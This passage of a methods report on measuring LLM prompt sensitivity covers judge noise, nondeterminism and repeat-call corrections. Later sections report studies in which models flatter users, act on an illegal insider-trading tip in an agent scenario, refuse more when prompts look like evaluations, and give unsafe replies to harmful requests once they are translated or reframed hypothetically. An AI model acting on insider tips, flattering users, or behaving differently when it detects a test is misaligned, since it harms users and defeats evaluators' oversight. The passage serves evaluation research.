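Low variation doesn't prove that the grading is right, because a judge that accepted every reply would produce a standard deviation of zero. Hua and colleagues therefore had three students grade replies to 50 questions from each benchmark, in all twelve templates. The replies came from Gemma 2 on the multiple-choice tests and from GPT-4.1 mini on the rest. The judge agreed closely with the students' majority verdict (kappa 0.92 overall). Agreement was lowest on NarrativeQA, at 0.67, but the students agreed with one another only slightly more on that benchmark, at 0.69.

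The students' grades also show how often the model stayed right or stayed wrong across all twelve templates:

| Benchmark | Questions with the same mark in all 12 templates |
|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 80% |
| MATH | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | 52% |
| All six | 73% |

Of the 300 questions, 80 got at least one right and one wrong answer, and on GPQA Diamond almost half did. Hua and colleagues nevertheless read the figures above as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness. Humans graded these answers, so a rigid grading rule can't have caused the mixed results. The share of questions with mixed results would be lower with fewer templates, and some of the changes may be random, since nobody sent the same prompt twice.

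The students' grades also allow an estimate for a single pair of templates. On ARC, kappa between templates was 0.77. One minus this figure is the share of the variation that lies within questions, which is Brittlebench's brittleness score with a correction for the number of templates. If Gemma was right 90% of the time in the sample, as it was on the full test, the chance that two templates give different marks is

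(1 − 0.77) × 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 4%.

ARC-Challenge has 1,172 test questions. If 4% of marks flip between two templates, equally often in each direction, the difference in accuracy has a standard deviation of √(0.04/1,172), or 0.58 points. The standard deviation of one template's accuracy is then 0.58/√2, or 0.41 points, close to the half point that Hua and colleagues observed. Balanced flips would therefore produce an average about as steady as Gemma's.

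The evidence supports the claim that log-likelihood scoring greatly exaggerated how much average accuracy and model rankings depend on the template. It does not support the wider claim that models' answers are robust to the template. The experiment did not include typos or reworded questions, so its results don't apply to them.

### Errors the judge adds

Hua and colleagues regraded ARC with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The results for most models barely changed, but the standard deviation for Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 2.0 points to 0.5. Most of Gemini's apparent sensitivity therefore depended on the judge. Its average also rose, from 95.1% to 95.9%. Both changes would follow if the first judge, Gemini itself, had wrongly rejected 5% of the answers under only two of the twelve templates.

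A judge can also change its verdict on the same reply. For *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two OpenAI models compared pairs of answers to 29 tasks, with 50 trials per pair at temperature 1 and 10 at temperature 0. Temperature controls the randomness of a model's output, and 0 is the lowest setting. The flip rate here is the share of trials that differ from the majority verdict:

| Judge | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
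|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 13.9% | 7.9% |

Two single trials disagree at least this often, so the noise floor is at least this high. But these figures probably overstate the problem for a brittleness benchmark. The judges had to choose the better of two strong answers, which is harder than matching a reply to a gold label. Yagubyan also randomized the order of the two answers between trials, which may have caused some of the flips.

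Matching short answers to a gold label seems much more reliable. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people regraded 400 short answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash had graded. Gemini's kappa with them was 0.97 and 0.93, and their kappa with each other was 0.95.

Even rare random errors inflate the flip rate. Suppose the judge gives the wrong mark 2% of the time, independently for each reply. Two replies that deserve the same mark will then get different ones 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 3.9% of the time. A true flip rate of 5% would come out as

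0.05 + (1 − 2 × 0.05) × 0.039 = 8.5%.

The accuracy drop would hardly change, because the errors would affect both forms of the prompt equally. A harness can measure this noise by sending a sample of replies to the judge twice.

Errors that depend on the style of a reply do affect the drop. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, a judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers but wrongly accepted only 0.9%. It was strict about correct answers that left out detail. Human raters accepted 72% of the answers, so the judge rejected about one in seven of the correct ones. If a variant led a model to reply more briefly and the judge then rejected two in seven, accuracy would seem to fall by about 10 points even if the substance of every answer stayed the same.

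Formatting can also affect a judge's grades. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one in markdown with headings and bullet points. Four of the judges chose markdown in 73% to 97% of a sample of 30 pairs, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. A prompt variant that elicits more markdown could therefore score higher, though a judge that only checks the answer against a gold label may be less susceptible.

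Repeating the judgment won't expose such a bias. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, and the one with the highest test-retest reliability, Qwen 3 8B at 0.992, also had the strongest bias toward an answer because of its position. The paper found almost no bias toward longer answers, but only with one judging prompt.

Using several judges reduces random errors more than shared ones. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) takes the majority verdict of three judges from different companies and removes the model's reasoning before they grade the answer. If each judge were wrong 5% of the time, the majority would be wrong 0.7% of the time if their errors were independent, but 5% of the time if they all made the same errors. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes a shared error in which judges give low scores to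 correct answers that the reference answer omits.

The judge's own prompt is another source of variation. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) follows up Hua and colleagues' argument by measuring how much sensitivity remains in the judge after it replaces the fixed rules. The study gave 25 judges each item in two wordings and sent each wording twice. On all four tasks, rewording changed more verdicts than repetition did. The effect was largest when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, at about three times the next largest. A harness should therefore have the judge return only match or no match, and use the same judging prompt for the base prompt and the variant.

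A direct check for style bias is to write each of 50 right and 50 wrong answers in every format the variants elicit, then send them all to the judge. Any verdict that changes with the format is an error by the judge.

### Replies without an answer

Benchmarks differ in how they score replies in which no grader can find an answer. *JMed48k* (2026), a set of Japanese medical licensing questions, counts refusals and unreadable replies as wrong, so that every model is scored on the same number of questions and none can raise its score by skipping hard ones. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* sends unreadable multiple-choice replies to a judge and leaves them out of the accuracy figure if the judge can't find an answer either.

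Whether unreadable replies are counted as wrong or left out can determine whether a benchmark reports a drop in accuracy. Suppose a model answers correctly in 85% of its readable replies to both forms of the prompt, but 2% of its replies to the base prompts and 10% of its replies to the variants are unreadable. Counting those as wrong gives accuracies of 83.3% and 76.5%, a drop of 6.8 points. Leaving them out gives no drop. A benchmark should publish both results, along with the share of unreadable replies for each form of the prompt, because the first doesn't show why accuracy fell and the second omits the replies that made it fall. When it leaves out one reply, it should also leave out the other reply in the pair, or the two accuracies will cover different questions.

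It is worse to substitute a random option when a model produces no answer, as *ABCD* does. In a paired test with four options, two unreadable replies to the same question would then appear to disagree 75% of the time.

A harness can avoid these problems by recording one of four outcomes for each call:

| Outcome | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | "Option [Mercury]" | Grade it |
| Unreadable | A reply that names two options | Send it to a judge, then report it separately |
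| Refusal | "I can't help with that" | Report it separately |
| Incomplete | A timeout or a reply cut off by the length limit | Repeat the call and record the failure |

*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) similarly tracks incomplete calls and invalid formats separately, since they may reflect the test software or the model's ability to follow a format. Bellibatlu and colleagues also separate refusals from unreadable output, which is useful because a refusal may be reasonable. When *JMed48k* removed the images from its questions, some GPT-5 models returned an empty answer and explained that the figure was missing. If a model answers the base prompt but reports that something is missing from the variant, the tester should check whether the variant is damaged.

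The harness should also record how it obtained each grade. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* labels each one as coming from a pattern, a judge or the fallback judge. If many more replies go to the fallback judge under one variant, that variant has changed how the model writes its answers, even if accuracy is steady.

### Comparing two answers

To compute the disagreement rate, the harness has to compare the two answers with each other as well as with the gold label. It first has to normalize them, converting equivalent answers to the same form. For multiple-choice questions, it replaces each letter or number with the text of the option, so "B", "2" and "Option [Mercury]" all become "Mercury". For math, it compares the values of the expressions. For other short answers, it can remove differences in capitalization and spacing and then ask a judge whether the two mean the same thing.

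Normalization rules are easy to misapply. The rule for NarrativeQA removes the article "a", so on a multiple-choice test it could delete the answer "A". Removing punctuation can turn 3.5 into 35.

If each question has one correct answer, the judge needs to compare only the pairs in which both answers are wrong. The worked example with 1,000 items has 110 such pairs.

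## Irrelevant text and repeated calls: separating prompt effects from random variation

Hua and colleagues sent each prompt only once, so some of the answers that changed between their templates might also have changed if the same prompt had been repeated. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, sent each original question 20 times, which let them estimate how much of the change was random. They also altered the prompt without rewording the question, by putting pages of meaningless text before it.

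### Ten meaningless contexts

The researchers generated a vocabulary of 10,000 random strings of 3 to 8 letters, such as "grfogdm" and "cfkywa", and filtered out real English words. They joined these pseudo-words at random into ten contexts of 10,000 tokens each, or about 21,000 characters. Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. The model received a context as a separate message, followed by the question.

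The experiment used 190 questions from GPQA Diamond and 500 each from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), SimpleQA Verified and Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very difficult academic questions). Each of the eight models answered every question 20 times without a context and twice after each of the ten contexts, or 67,600 calls per model. The temperature was 1, and reasoning was off or at the lowest setting the model allowed. GPT-5.4 mini graded the answers.

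Adding pseudo-words around a question can't damage it the way a paraphrase can. The question, its options and the instruction keep their exact wording, and pseudo-words can't add a condition, drop a negation or give a hint. A person would ignore them and answer as before, so the gold labels don't need rechecking. However, the experiment measures sensitivity to the text around a question, which may differ from sensitivity to its wording.

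### Instability and its noise floor

For each question, Zhang and colleagues subtracted the accuracy without a context from the average accuracy over the ten contexts. Suppose four questions change like this:

| Question | No context | With contexts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 90% | 60% | −30 |
| 3 | 50% | 80% | +30 |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Overall accuracy stays at 60%. The researchers define "instability" as the average size of the changes, ignoring their direction, which is 15 points here. Their second measure, "worst-tail degradation", is the average drop among the 10% of questions with the largest drops.

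Instability does not capture changes in accuracy that cancel out across contexts. If one context raises a question's accuracy from 50% to 100% and another lowers it to 0%, the average over contexts is still 50%, and the question counts as stable.

Both measures tend to come out above zero even if the contexts have no effect. A model that gets a question right half the time might be right 12 times in one set of 20 calls and 8 times in the next. The average gap between two such sets is 12.6 percentage points. Worst-tail degradation is inflated further because it selects the questions whose scores dropped most by chance.

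To estimate this noise floor, the researchers simulated an experiment in which the contexts had no effect. For each question, they drew marks at random, with replacement, from the 20 calls without a context. They used 20 of the drawn marks as a simulated baseline and another ten pairs as simulated contexts. Because all the marks came from the same calls, any difference between the two groups was due to chance. They computed both measures, repeated the simulation 1,000 times and averaged the results, then subtracted these averages from the observed measures.

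Subtraction removes too much when the real effects are large. If the contexts lower a question's accuracy by 60 points, chance makes the measured drop larger about as often as smaller, so chance adds nothing to the drop on average. As a check, Zhang and colleagues used half of the calls to choose the worst tenth of the questions and the other half to measure the loss on them. By their published figures, this method gave a larger loss than subtraction in 31 of 32 model-dataset combinations, so the worst-tail results below are probably a little low.

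### What the contexts changed

The table gives results on GPQA Diamond, in percentage points. The last two columns show the figures after the subtraction, which can be off by 0.1 because of rounding.

| Model | Change in accuracy | Observed instability | Noise floor | Corrected instability | Corrected worst-tail loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.6 | 9.5 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.8 | 9.8 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
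| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −0.2 | 8.5 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.1 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 8.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.0 | 13.9 | 2.6 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +8.5 | 16.4 | 2.8 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

GPT-5.5 was the steadiest of the models run without reasoning. Its overall accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of the four datasets, but its accuracy on the worst tenth of questions fell by up to 12.2 points. For Mistral Large 3, the drop on the worst tenth reached 53.2 points on GPQA Diamond. This estimate is imprecise because a tenth of that dataset is only 19 questions. Before the correction, the drop was 65.3 points, with a 95% interval from 49 to 79.

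Correcting for the noise floor changes how the models compare. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek have similar observed instability, but GPT-5.4's corrected instability is twice DeepSeek's. For gpt-oss-120b, about 80% of the observed instability was noise. Gibberish also changed average accuracy in some cases, raising Gemini's on GPQA by 8.5 points and lowering DeepSeek's on SimpleQA by 5.9.

In one of GPT-5.4's failures, on the question 22 / 2 + 9, the right and wrong replies differed only slightly. Both began with "A. 19". Without a context, the model then worked out that the answer was 20 and corrected itself to option H. With a context, it wrote that 11 + 9 = 19 and stuck with A. A grader that read only the first letter would have marked both replies wrong and found no change. Arithmetic and bookkeeping slips like the one in the second reply made up 62% of the new errors on MMLU-Pro.

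The contexts affected different questions in different models. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' changes averaged 0.00. The 50 questions with the largest losses in one model included about 8 of the 50 for another, compared with 5 expected by chance. Noise can't explain the lack of correlation, because each model's changes correlated at 0.73 on average between two halves of its calls. The low overlap also rules out damaged questions as the main cause. Questions that three judge models flagged as ambiguous were no more likely to change than the rest.

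A model's answers changed more on questions where it was already unsure. The raw rank correlation between uncertainty and the size of the change was 0.66, but it fell to 0.21 when the researchers measured the two on separate calls. Most of the apparent link came from calculating both from the same noisy marks.

GPT-5.4's answers also became unstable when the pseudo-words were replaced with random web pages, random tokens, or earlier questions and their answers. Ten tokens of gibberish were enough to cause instability. But the questions whose answers changed after ten tokens were mostly different from those whose answers changed after 10,000, with a correlation of only 0.08.

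Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step cut its worst-tail loss on MMLU-Pro from 19.7 to 6.4 points. The reduction was smaller on SimpleQA, from 11.8 to 7.6, where failures are mostly wrong facts. Turning on low reasoning effort sharply reduced GPT-5.4's instability, but going from medium to high did not reduce its worst-tail loss. Most of the headline figures are for models running without reasoning, which many users have on and users of some newer models can't turn off.

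Higher accuracy did not always come with greater stability. Google's Gemma 4 12B scored 58.5% on MMLU before post-training (the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant) and 78.5% after it, but its worst-tail loss also rose, from 24.5 to 40.7 points. Zhang and colleagues read the probabilities of this model's answers directly, so sampling noise did not affect these figures. A more accurate model can lose more points, but the result still counts against Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' view that models become robust on a task as they master it.

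### Why identical calls differ

Much of the randomness is deliberate. At each step a model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting sharpens or flattens them. If B has a probability of 70% and C has 30% at temperature 1, then B has 84% at temperature 0.5 and 100% at temperature 0.

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked models each question in a corrected version of MMLU ten times with identical wording. At temperature 1, Llama 3 8B Instruct averaged 61.6% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points between runs. Yet it gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten on only half of the questions, compared with 94% for Llama 3.3 70B. Accuracy can therefore stay steady while individual answers change even when the wording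 is fixed, a pattern that several paraphrase studies report as an effect of wording.

Identical prompts often get different replies even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the cause to rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order of an addition can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one is picked, and the rest of the reply depends on that choice.

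The lab asked Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. The first 102 tokens were identical in every reply. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab used software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were the same. A one-letter answer has far fewer chances to diverge than a reply of 1,000 tokens. Reasoning models have more chances to diverge, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences early in their reasoning can grow into different chains of thought and change accuracy.

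Testers who run a model on their own hardware can remove this variation, but the model runs more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34%. SGLang also accepts a random seed for each request, so replies can be repeatable above temperature 0 too. But a fixed seed only hides the randomness. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem, one seed may produce a right answer every time, and any edit that changes an early token in the model's reasoning effectively gives it a new 50% chance. The tester would measure a noise floor of zero and attribute every flip to the edit. Averaging over several seeds avoids this mistake.

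Commercial services offer less control. Anthropic stated in a 2025 API reference that results would not be fully deterministic even at temperature 0. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide describes a seed setting that makes outputs "(mostly) deterministic". It also describes a system fingerprint, a code that helps users notice changes to the model's configuration. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, warns that replies can vary even when the seed and fingerprint match, and that longer replies generally vary more.

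Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out the temperature setting because some values return an error. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. A harness that sets temperature to 0 could then record a value that never took effect, with no error to reveal the problem.

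Providers also change the models behind their APIs, often without announcing it. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints (each one model from one provider) for more than four months. Every hour they sent the letter "x" and recorded the log probabilities of the first token of the reply. These fluctuated from call to call, so the researchers looked for shifts in their averages. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none at OpenAI. No provider confirmed a particular change, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

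That is 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. At this rate, a week-long test has about a 1.6% chance of overlapping with a change, but two tests six months apart have about a 35% chance of using different versions. A tester who sends all the base prompts in March and all the variants in September could therefore mistake an update for brittleness. Sending both sets in random order over the same few days makes an update affect them about equally. Chauvin and colleagues' check costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint, but it needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints they reached through OpenRouter returned. For endpoints that don't return them, a tester can send a fixed set of base prompts at the start and end of the run and compare the answers.

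### Whether to lower the temperature

Even where the temperature setting works, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against lowering it to cut noise. It gives an example of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 100%. At temperature 1, the variance of a single mark is 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between questions and 1/6 from random sampling. Averaging four calls per question cuts the sampling part to 1/24 and the total to 1/8.

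At temperature 0, the model is always right on questions where its chance of answering correctly was above 50% and always wrong on the others. This removes the sampling noise but raises the variance between questions to 1/4, which repeated calls can't reduce. Lowering the temperature can also change the score. If the chances are spread evenly between one third and 100%, accuracy is 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature 0. The effect can be larger in practice. Pinhanez and colleagues found that the base version of Llama 3 8B scored 43% at temperature 1 and 59% at 0.3.

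For brittleness the distortion can go either way. On a true-or-false question, the variant might change the chance of a right answer like this:

| Chance of a right answer, base to variant | Change at temperature 1 | Result at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% to 55% | 40 points | Right both times |
| 55% to 45% | 10 points | Right, then wrong |

At temperature 0, the large change disappears and the small one flips the answer completely. A benchmark should run the model at the temperature people will use, which for many commercial models is the default, and measure the noise at that temperature.

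### A corrected disagreement rate

Zhang and colleagues' noise correction applies to measures based on marks. The disagreement rate also counts changes between wrong answers, so it needs its own correction. None of the studies discussed so far includes one, though it takes only a few lines to derive.

For one item, let *p* be the probability of each possible answer to the base prompt, and let *q* be the probability of the same answer to the variant. Two replies to the base prompt agree with probability Σ*p*², where the sum runs over all possible answers. Two replies to the variant agree with probability Σ*q*², and one reply to each agrees with probability Σ*pq*. The corrected rate is the disagreement between the two prompts minus the average disagreement within each:

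(1 − Σ*pq*) − ½[(1 − Σ*p*²) + (1 − Σ*q*²)] = ½Σ(*p* − *q*)².

The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so it is zero only when *p* and *q* are equal for every answer, which means the variant does not change any answer's probability.

Suppose a model answers the planet question with Mercury 90% of the time and Venus 10% of the time, and the variant changes the split to 70% and 30%. If we sample one reply to each prompt, the two replies differ 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 34% of the time. Two replies to the base prompt differ 18% of the time, and two replies to the variant differ 42% of the time, for an average of 30%. Random variation therefore accounts for 30 of the 34 percentage points of disagreement, and the change in wording accounts for the other 4.

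The harness has to repeat both prompts. Subtracting only the base prompt's 18% would attribute 16 points to the wording. If the prompts swapped roles, the same method would subtract 42% and give −8 points, even though the difference between the wordings would be the same.

The corrected rate is only 4 points, even though the variant made Venus three times as likely, because the calculation squares the differences in probability. With only two possible answers, the rate equals the square of the change in probability, here 0.2² = 0.04, so its square root recovers the 20-point shift. A 5-point shift would give a corrected rate of only 0.25%. The square root of the average rate is therefore worth reporting too, since it gives the typical size of a shift when answers are marked right or wrong. For right-or-wrong marking, Zhang and colleagues estimate the same squared change in an appendix by multiplying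 two estimates from separate halves of their calls. If a model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, there is no noise to remove, and the corrected rate equals the ordinary disagreement rate.

### How many repeats

Two calls for each form of the prompt are enough to estimate the average prompt effect over a dataset. For each item, they give four base-variant pairs of replies, one base-base pair and one variant-variant pair. The estimate for a single item is crude and can be negative. The harness should keep the negative values, because replacing them with zero would push the average up.

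The benchmark should also compare only separate calls, never a call with itself. Putting the observed shares directly into ½Σ(*p* − *q*)² counts some random variation as a prompt effect. In the planet example, the result would average 19% with two calls per prompt and 5.5% with twenty, although the true value is 4%.

If all 1,000 items in a dataset behaved like the planet question, two calls per prompt would give an estimate of 4.0 ± 1.9 points, and four calls would give 4.0 ± 1.0. More repeats help most when much of the disagreement is random. When a few items flip completely and the rest never change, repeats barely reduce the uncertainty, and adding items is a better use of the money.

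Extra variants can also be a better use of calls than extra repeats. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites an analysis in which going from 1 to 20 repeats raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. This is a good reason not to send every prompt 20 times when the aim is a stable average score. Separating the effect of wording from random variation still requires sending the same prompt a second time.

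Claims about particular questions need many more calls. For a question that a model gets right half the time, 20 calls per condition measure the change in accuracy only to within about 31 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues classified GPT-5.4's errors on questions whose accuracy changed by more than 20 points. A question with a 50% chance of a right answer would show a change that large about 15% of the time by chance alone, so some of the errors they classified were probably unrelated to the contexts.

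### What a single-run study can claim

Studies that send each prompt once, such as Brittlebench, can still report the accuracy drop and test its significance. Random variation between calls doesn't bias the drop, so McNemar's test and the confidence interval remain valid.

The flip rate from a single run overstates the effect of the wording, but it sets an upper limit on that effect. On any item, the chance of a flip is at least as large as the change in the chance of a right answer. The average of those changes, ignoring direction, is at least as large as the overall drop in accuracy. In the worked example with 1,000 items, the drop was 3 points and the flip rate was 11%, so the new wording changed the chance of a right answer by an average of 3 to 11 points per item, apart from sampling error. These results can't narrow that range or identify which of the 110 flipped items the wording affected.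 Single-run flip rates also can't be used to rank models by their sensitivity to wording, because a model with noisier replies will flip more often under any wording.

A tester can narrow the range without repeating the whole study by sending a random 200 of the questions a second time, in both forms. This would measure a noise floor of around 10% to within 3 or 4 points. The same grader scores the repeats, so the floor for correctness flips also includes a judge's random errors. In the worked example, 15.5% of the answers differed, so a floor of 10% would leave about 5.5 points attributable to the wording.

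## Alignment tests and human annotators: prompts without a fixed right answer

Most of the tests described so far need a gold label, but many prompts don't have one. Suppose a tester sends a mediocre poem with the question "I wrote this. Is it any good?" and a judge decides whether the reply flatters the poet. This tests for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. It is one of many alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example by being honest or refusing dangerous requests.

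Much of the method still works when prompts have no fixed right answer, but there is no accuracy drop to report. The harness can pair a base prompt with a variant, count the pairs whose replies get different marks, and subtract the noise floor. McNemar's test can show whether flattery becomes more common under the variant. If 30% of replies flatter the poet under one wording and 45% under another, the rate has moved by 15 points, but the data don't show which rate describes the model better. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that rewording the judge's instructions also shifts safety scores.

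### When rewording changes the situation

The gold label for the planet question is a fact of astronomy, so it stays the same whether a tester makes the question polite, urgent or casual. In a sycophancy test, tone is part of what the model responds to. A user who writes "I'd be grateful for your honest opinion" is asking for a verdict on the poem, as in the base prompt, but also for honesty, which is the behavior the test measures. Writing "I'm so proud of this" encourages flattery instead. If a model flatters the proud poet more often, it has reacted to a real difference between the prompts.

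A paraphrase can also make a prompt look more or less like a test. In *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, six models refused prompts labeled as evaluations 7.5 to 13 points more often than prompts labeled as ordinary use. The two groups weren't rewordings of the same prompts, so differences in content may explain part of the gap.

For an alignment test, the tester should check not only that two prompts mean the same thing but also that they call for the same behavior, which should be written down. A trading agent should refuse to use inside information whatever its employer is called. It is less clear that a nervous beginner and a professional poet should get the same reply.

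### Alignment scores under many wordings

In a five-day project in 2026, a small team tested 26 prompt variations on 14 models. They grouped the variations into tiers by expected effect, from formatting and typos up to changes of tone, sentiment and framing. Some variations had positive and negative versions or several strengths. GPT-4o mini wrote all the variations. The base prompts came from MASK, which tests honesty; APE, which tests whether a model attempts to persuade; and the team's own sycophancy test. GPT-4o gave yes-or-no scores for honesty and persuasion, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored sycophancy from 0 to 1.

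The team expected more capable models' answers to change less and higher tiers to have larger effects, but found no clear relation in either case. This is weak evidence against the two hypotheses because the experiment was small. The honesty and persuasion tests had two base prompts each, with four replies to each variation and 20 to each base prompt. For a model that is honest half the time, the measured change in the honesty rate would have a standard error of about 19 points, so a real shift of 30 points could easily go unnoticed.

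On the sycophancy test, rewording changed nearly every model's score by more than repeating the base prompt did. Only hypothetical framing moved scores in a consistent direction, raising sycophancy, especially in less capable models. A few older Llama models account for much of that pattern, and hypothetical framing arguably changes what is being asked.

*Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, by the organization Aithos, took the opposite approach, testing one scenario in 36 wordings with 300 runs of each. The model plays a trading agent that receives an illegal tip about a merger. Llama 3.3 70B acted on the tip in 88% of runs when its firm was called Phoenix Asset Management and in 43% when it was called Meridian Partners. This 45-point difference has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so chance can't explain it.

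Some of the full rewrites changed more than names. In one, the announcement mentioned in the tip is due tomorrow, while the original has no date. A tip with a deadline may be more tempting, so a shift in the model's answer under that rewrite is harder to interpret than one caused by a different company name.

GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to trade on the tip in every wording of the prompt. Aithos rightly doesn't treat this as proof of general robustness. When a model's trading rate is zero, small changes in its inclination to trade don't show up in the score, but a more tempting scenario might reveal them.

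These results show why an alignment test needs a reworded control. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn wrote the trading scenario partly to study how pressure affects an agent's willingness to break the law. Suppose a researcher adds a sentence about pressure and violations rise by 20 points. If a new company name can move the rate by 45 points, the rise may have little to do with pressure. The researcher should write the scenario in several wordings, run each with and without the pressure, and check whether the difference holds across them.

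### Safe in one wording, unsafe in another

In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) sent five models 370 harmful requests in five forms. These were the original English, a paraphrase made by translating it into another language and back, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each reply contained usable harmful content. It also checked that each rewrite kept the harmful intent, because complying with a rewrite that lost it would be harmless.

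Of 20 comparisons with the original wording, six were significant after correction for multiple tests, and most of those were shifts toward safer replies. Unsafe replies increased significantly only for GPT-4o mini under Chinese translation, where 24 replies became unsafe and 2 became safe. The overall rates understate how much replies to individual requests changed. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of requests got a safe reply in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one other form.

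To measure how much replies vary without rewording, the team sent GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 the original wording five times at temperature 0. DeepSeek's text differed in 98% of the repeats, but neither model's replies changed from safe to unsafe. The team didn't run this check on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest share of requests whose replies became unsafe after rewording, so random variation may account for some of that result.

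Zhou and colleagues conclude that testing only the original wording underestimates unsafe behavior. That is true for an attacker who tries all five forms of a request. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unsafe reply to 14.9% of requests in the original wording and to 27.8% in at least one form. The second figure can rise but not fall as testers add forms. For someone who uses one form at random, the relevant figure is the average over the five, which was 10.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average was also below the original rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, so the original wording overstated the average risk for three of the five models.

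### Giving people the same prompts

Annotation, in which people or models label texts by category, has a related problem in that careful people often disagree about whether a comment is offensive. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) cites survey research showing that people's answers also shift when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. In the paper's own test, restructuring the clauses of an annotation prompt moved a model's labels by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to other phrasings. Without a human comparison, it is hard to know whether the model was brittle or the new prompt justified different labels.

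In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) compared how prompt changes affect human annotators and language models. They expected "neutral" changes, such as typos, synonyms, and different punctuation or label order, not to change people's answers. "Sensitive" changes included new labels, added definitions and a request for a confidence score. Five open-weight models labeled texts for offensiveness, politeness, irony and emotion, giving 100 valid replies to each prompt for each text.

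For offensiveness and emotion, the researchers also gave people the base prompt and nine variants. Ten people labeled each text under each prompt. Each participant saw only one version of a task, because a person may remember an earlier answer. Comparisons between prompts therefore use the same texts but different people.

The researchers compared the answers to each variant with those to the base prompt using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. The table shows scores averaged over the five models. The last column gives the result of a chi-squared test on the human answers.

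| Task | Change to the prompt | Models | People | Human shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | "or" becomes "and" in the list of labels | 0.06 | 0.31 | Not significant |
| | Misspelled labels | 0.23 | 0.29 | Not significant |
| | Labels in reverse order | 0.27 | 0.32 | *p* < 0.05 |
| | Added definitions | 0.27 | 0.33 | *p* < 0.01 |
| | Request for a confidence score | 0.35 | 0.33 | *p* < 0.05 |
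| | Seven-point scale in place of five labels | 0.47 | 0.35 | *p* < 0.001 |
| Emotion | Labels in shuffled order | 0.21 | 0.29 | Not significant |
| | Misspelled labels | 0.25 | 0.34 | *p* < 0.01 |
| | Request to take care | 0.07 | 0.34 | *p* < 0.05 |
| | Alternative labels | 0.42 | 0.44 | *p* < 0.001 |

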